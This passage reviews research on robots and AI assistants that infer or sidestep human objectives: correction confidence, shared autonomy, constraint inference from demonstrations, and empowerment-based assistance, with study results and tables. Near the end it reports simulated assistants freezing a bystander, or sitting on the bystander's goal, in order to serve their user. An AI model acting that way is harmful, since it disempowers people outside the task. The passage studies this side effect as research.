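Suppose a person pushes the arm 1 unit down and 3 units sideways. The effort is 1² + 3² = 10, but an effort of 1 would have lowered the arm just as far, so the wasted effort W is 9 and β̂ is 0.11. If the person instead pushes 1 unit down and 0.3 units sideways, W is only 0.09 and β̂ is 11. The second push was probably meant to change the arm's height, while the first was probably meant to change something else.

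To decide which values of β̂ count as low, Bobu and colleagues recorded 12 people correcting a known feature or an unknown one, and fitted a distribution of β̂ for each case. If a value of 0.11 is nine times as common when people correct an unknown feature, and the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the chance that this push concerned height is 10 per cent. The program then changes its weight for height only slightly, and if the chance were zero it would not change the weight at all.

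Twelve people then corrected a robot that was learning as it worked. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, this method brought its later behaviour closer to what they wanted than ordinary learning did (p = 0.001), and they reported fewer unwanted changes. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well.

Like IRL, the calculation has the weakness of treating efficient behaviour as a sign of a relevant aim. A person with a weak or unsteady arm may push clumsily when correcting something the robot's model includes, and the program will discount the correction. The program can also assign high confidence to a wrong interpretation. If the woman pushes the robot's arm straight down because it blocks her view of the television, β̂ will be high and the robot will learn to carry cups low.

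### Handing back control and learning the new aim

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, apply the same idea to a person who is steering a robot arm. For each known aim, the program computes

β̂ = tk / (2 × detour)

where t is the number of steps so far, k is the number of components in each action, and the detour is the extra cost of the path compared with the best path for that aim. The machine's share of the command depends on the β̂ of the most likely aim:

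α = max(0, 1 − 1/β̂)

After 20 steps with three components each, the hand moving toward the spoon has a β̂ of 60/120, or 0.5, for the cup and 0.47 for the bottle. The machine supplies none of the command, although the ordinary calculation gives the cup a probability of 98 per cent. If the detour for the cup had been 6, the cup's β̂ would be 5 and the machine would supply 80 per cent of the command.

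When β̂ falls below a threshold for every known aim, the robot asks for demonstrations. The person controls the arm directly while giving them, so the assumption of manual operation is true. A maximum-entropy program then learns a neural network cost function for the new aim and adds it to the list of known aims.

Zurek and colleagues tested this with 11 people, who controlled a simulated arm from a keyboard. The three tasks were to reach a goal the robot knew, to reach a goal it didn't know, and to pour from a cup at an unknown location. Participants gave five demonstrations of each task that was unfamiliar to the robot. The study compared the method with no help and with blending that gave the robot more control as the arm approached the predicted goal.

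| Situation | Result with the new system |
|---|---|
| Known goal | About as good as blending; fewer key presses and smaller errors than with no help |
| Unfamiliar tasks, before learning | Close to no help; less effort (p = 0.0005) and smaller errors (p = 0.005) than with blending |
| Unfamiliar tasks, after learning | Less effort than with no help (p < 0.0001); clearest benefit in pouring |

Blending kept pulling people toward the wrong goal. In the pouring task it still scored well on smoothness, apparently because it held the arm at that goal and stopped people from pouring. Anyone who measured only smoothness would therefore have preferred blending.

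Most of the participants were young men with a technical background, and the keyboard doesn't reproduce the difficulty of operating a real arm. That difficulty could matter a great deal, because a person with a tremor who is reaching for the cup will also make large detours, so β̂ will fall and the machine will withdraw its help when they need it most. The demonstrations it then requests will also contain the tremor.

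### Learning hard limits from safe demonstrations

If testing fails to catch a mistaken objective, limiting what the machine may do reduces the harm. An ordinary penalty is a weak limit because a large enough reward can outweigh it. If driving on the verge loses 50 points but gains 51, the best policy is to drive on the verge. Scobee argues that safety requirements are better expressed as hard constraints, which rule out an action regardless of its reward.

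Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer such limits from demonstrations. They start with a simple known reward, such as a short path, and use the maximum-entropy model to predict where people would go if nothing were forbidden. Places that people should have used but never did are then suspicious. For N demonstrations and a proposed set of limits C, the probability of the recordings is

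P(recordings | C) = Π e^R(ξ) / Z(C)^N

where Z(C) adds up e^R(ξ) over all the trajectories that C still allows. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so the program can only raise this probability by making Z smaller. It therefore picks the limit that removes the most probable trajectories without forbidding anything a demonstrator did.

Suppose the model predicts that people crossing a room will walk through the middle 60 per cent of the time, round the left 25 per cent and round the right 15 per cent. Of ten people recorded, six go left and four go right. Forbidding the middle reduces Z to 40 per cent of its former value, which makes each recording 2.5 times as probable. All ten together become about 9,500 times as probable, so the program infers that the middle is off limits.

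If all ten had gone left, forbidding the right as well would have raised the probability by a further factor of 110, though the right may be safe. The program therefore adds one limit at a time and stops when the next would improve the match too little. This greedy method can miss the best set of limits, but two limits chosen in turn remove at least 75 per cent of the probability that the best pair would remove, and for longer lists the figure never falls below 63 per cent.

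In a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations, the limits the program found were all real, but it missed some, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Nobody heading for the goal would have made that move anyway. This kind of omission is harmless while people are acting alone, but it could become dangerous when an assistant has a wrong objective, because it may choose actions that sensible people never considered.

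Scobee and Sastry also had the program learn the ordinary reward from walks across the empty floor, then recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle. The program detected the obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three that were free. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) extends the method to continuous movement by approximating the movement with a table of states, and tests it on a pendulum.

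If a single demonstrator breaks the rule by cutting through the middle of the room, the method cannot learn that the middle is forbidden. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists valid demonstrations and known rewards as assumptions of this approach. A wrong reward causes the method to learn rules that don't exist. For example, people who avoid a patch of floor because it is cold will appear to obey a prohibition. Help during the recording can cause the same error. If a lane-keeping system held the car away from the verge, the method may attribute the system's limit to the driver.

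Scobee's dissertation also describes learning limits from the moments when a supervisor steps in to stop a robot. These moments contain violations by design, but the designer gets this data only when someone already thinks the robot is behaving unsafely.

### Helping without inferring an objective

An assistant can also try to make the person's actions count for more, whatever they are trying to do. Researchers call this influence over outcomes empowerment. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure it by the mutual information between the person's action a and a later state s:

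I(a; s) = Σ P(a) P(s|a) log₂ [P(s|a) / P(s)]

Suppose a person turns left or right equally often. If boxes block both ways, the person ends up in the same place whichever way they turn, so their choice gives 0 bits of information about where they end up. The information is 1 bit if each turn leads to a different room, and 0.53 bits if each turn leads to the intended room only 90 per cent of the time. An assistant that maximises this information will move the boxes, even though it doesn't know which room the person wants.

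In a large environment, the program can't list every future state, so it trains neural networks to distinguish states that followed an action from randomly chosen ones. The networks produce one score that depends on the person's action and another that doesn't, and the difference between the scores estimates the logarithm in the formula. The assistant learns by trial and error, using that difference as its reward.

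Myers and colleagues also prove that high influence guarantees a certain level of reward, averaged over the objectives a person might have. The proof assumes that all objectives of a certain broad kind are equally likely, that the person is noisily optimal, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. Because the guarantee applies only to the average, a particular user may still do badly.

They tested the method with simulated people. In a grid with two movable obstacles it did about as well in the end as an older empowerment method, and with five or more it did much better. In *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which the simulated cook copied recorded human play, the average scores were:

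| Kitchen | New method | Inferring the reward | Older empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In two kitchens, the random assistant did about as well as the one that inferred the reward, and in the third it did much better. The new method's lead is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a well-made IRL assistant. No real people took part in the tests.

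The approach fails when a person wants something that narrows their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them fewer places to go on holiday. On a smaller scale, a robot could keep a door open when its user wants to lock it. Giving a person more influence can also be unsafe. If a driver misjudges a bend, a car that responds more fully to the steering wheel will follow the driver's error more closely.

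Some of the same researchers later tried the idea with real users who were writing code. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to complete only what the programmer would predictably have typed, and then stop. The training examples end where the probability of the whole completion drops below 2^(−η), which is one in 16 at the study's setting of η = 4.

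Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model with a limit on suggestion length. Fourteen preferred the trained one (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the untrained version's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Its suggestions were also about half as long and much less frequent, so people may have preferred it just because it suggested less. The method needs a good prediction of what the person will do next, and it will also complete mistakes that are predictable.

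Other people can lose influence when the user gains it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with movable boxes. They counted the layouts in which the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random:

| What the assistant could do | Assistant that raises the user's influence | Assistant that infers the user's goal |
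|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Only the last two rows show a significant difference between the assistants. In those rows, the assistant that inferred the user's goal was worse for bystanders. Yang and colleagues suggest that it froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with its predictions. In other layouts, the assistant that raised the user's influence moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there.

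Adding the bystander's influence to the objective increased that influence in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where it had previously fallen and didn't change it significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends this approach by measuring each person's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals and combining the results across people. Such an assistant doesn't need to know what anyone wants, but its designer has to decide how much each person's influence should count.
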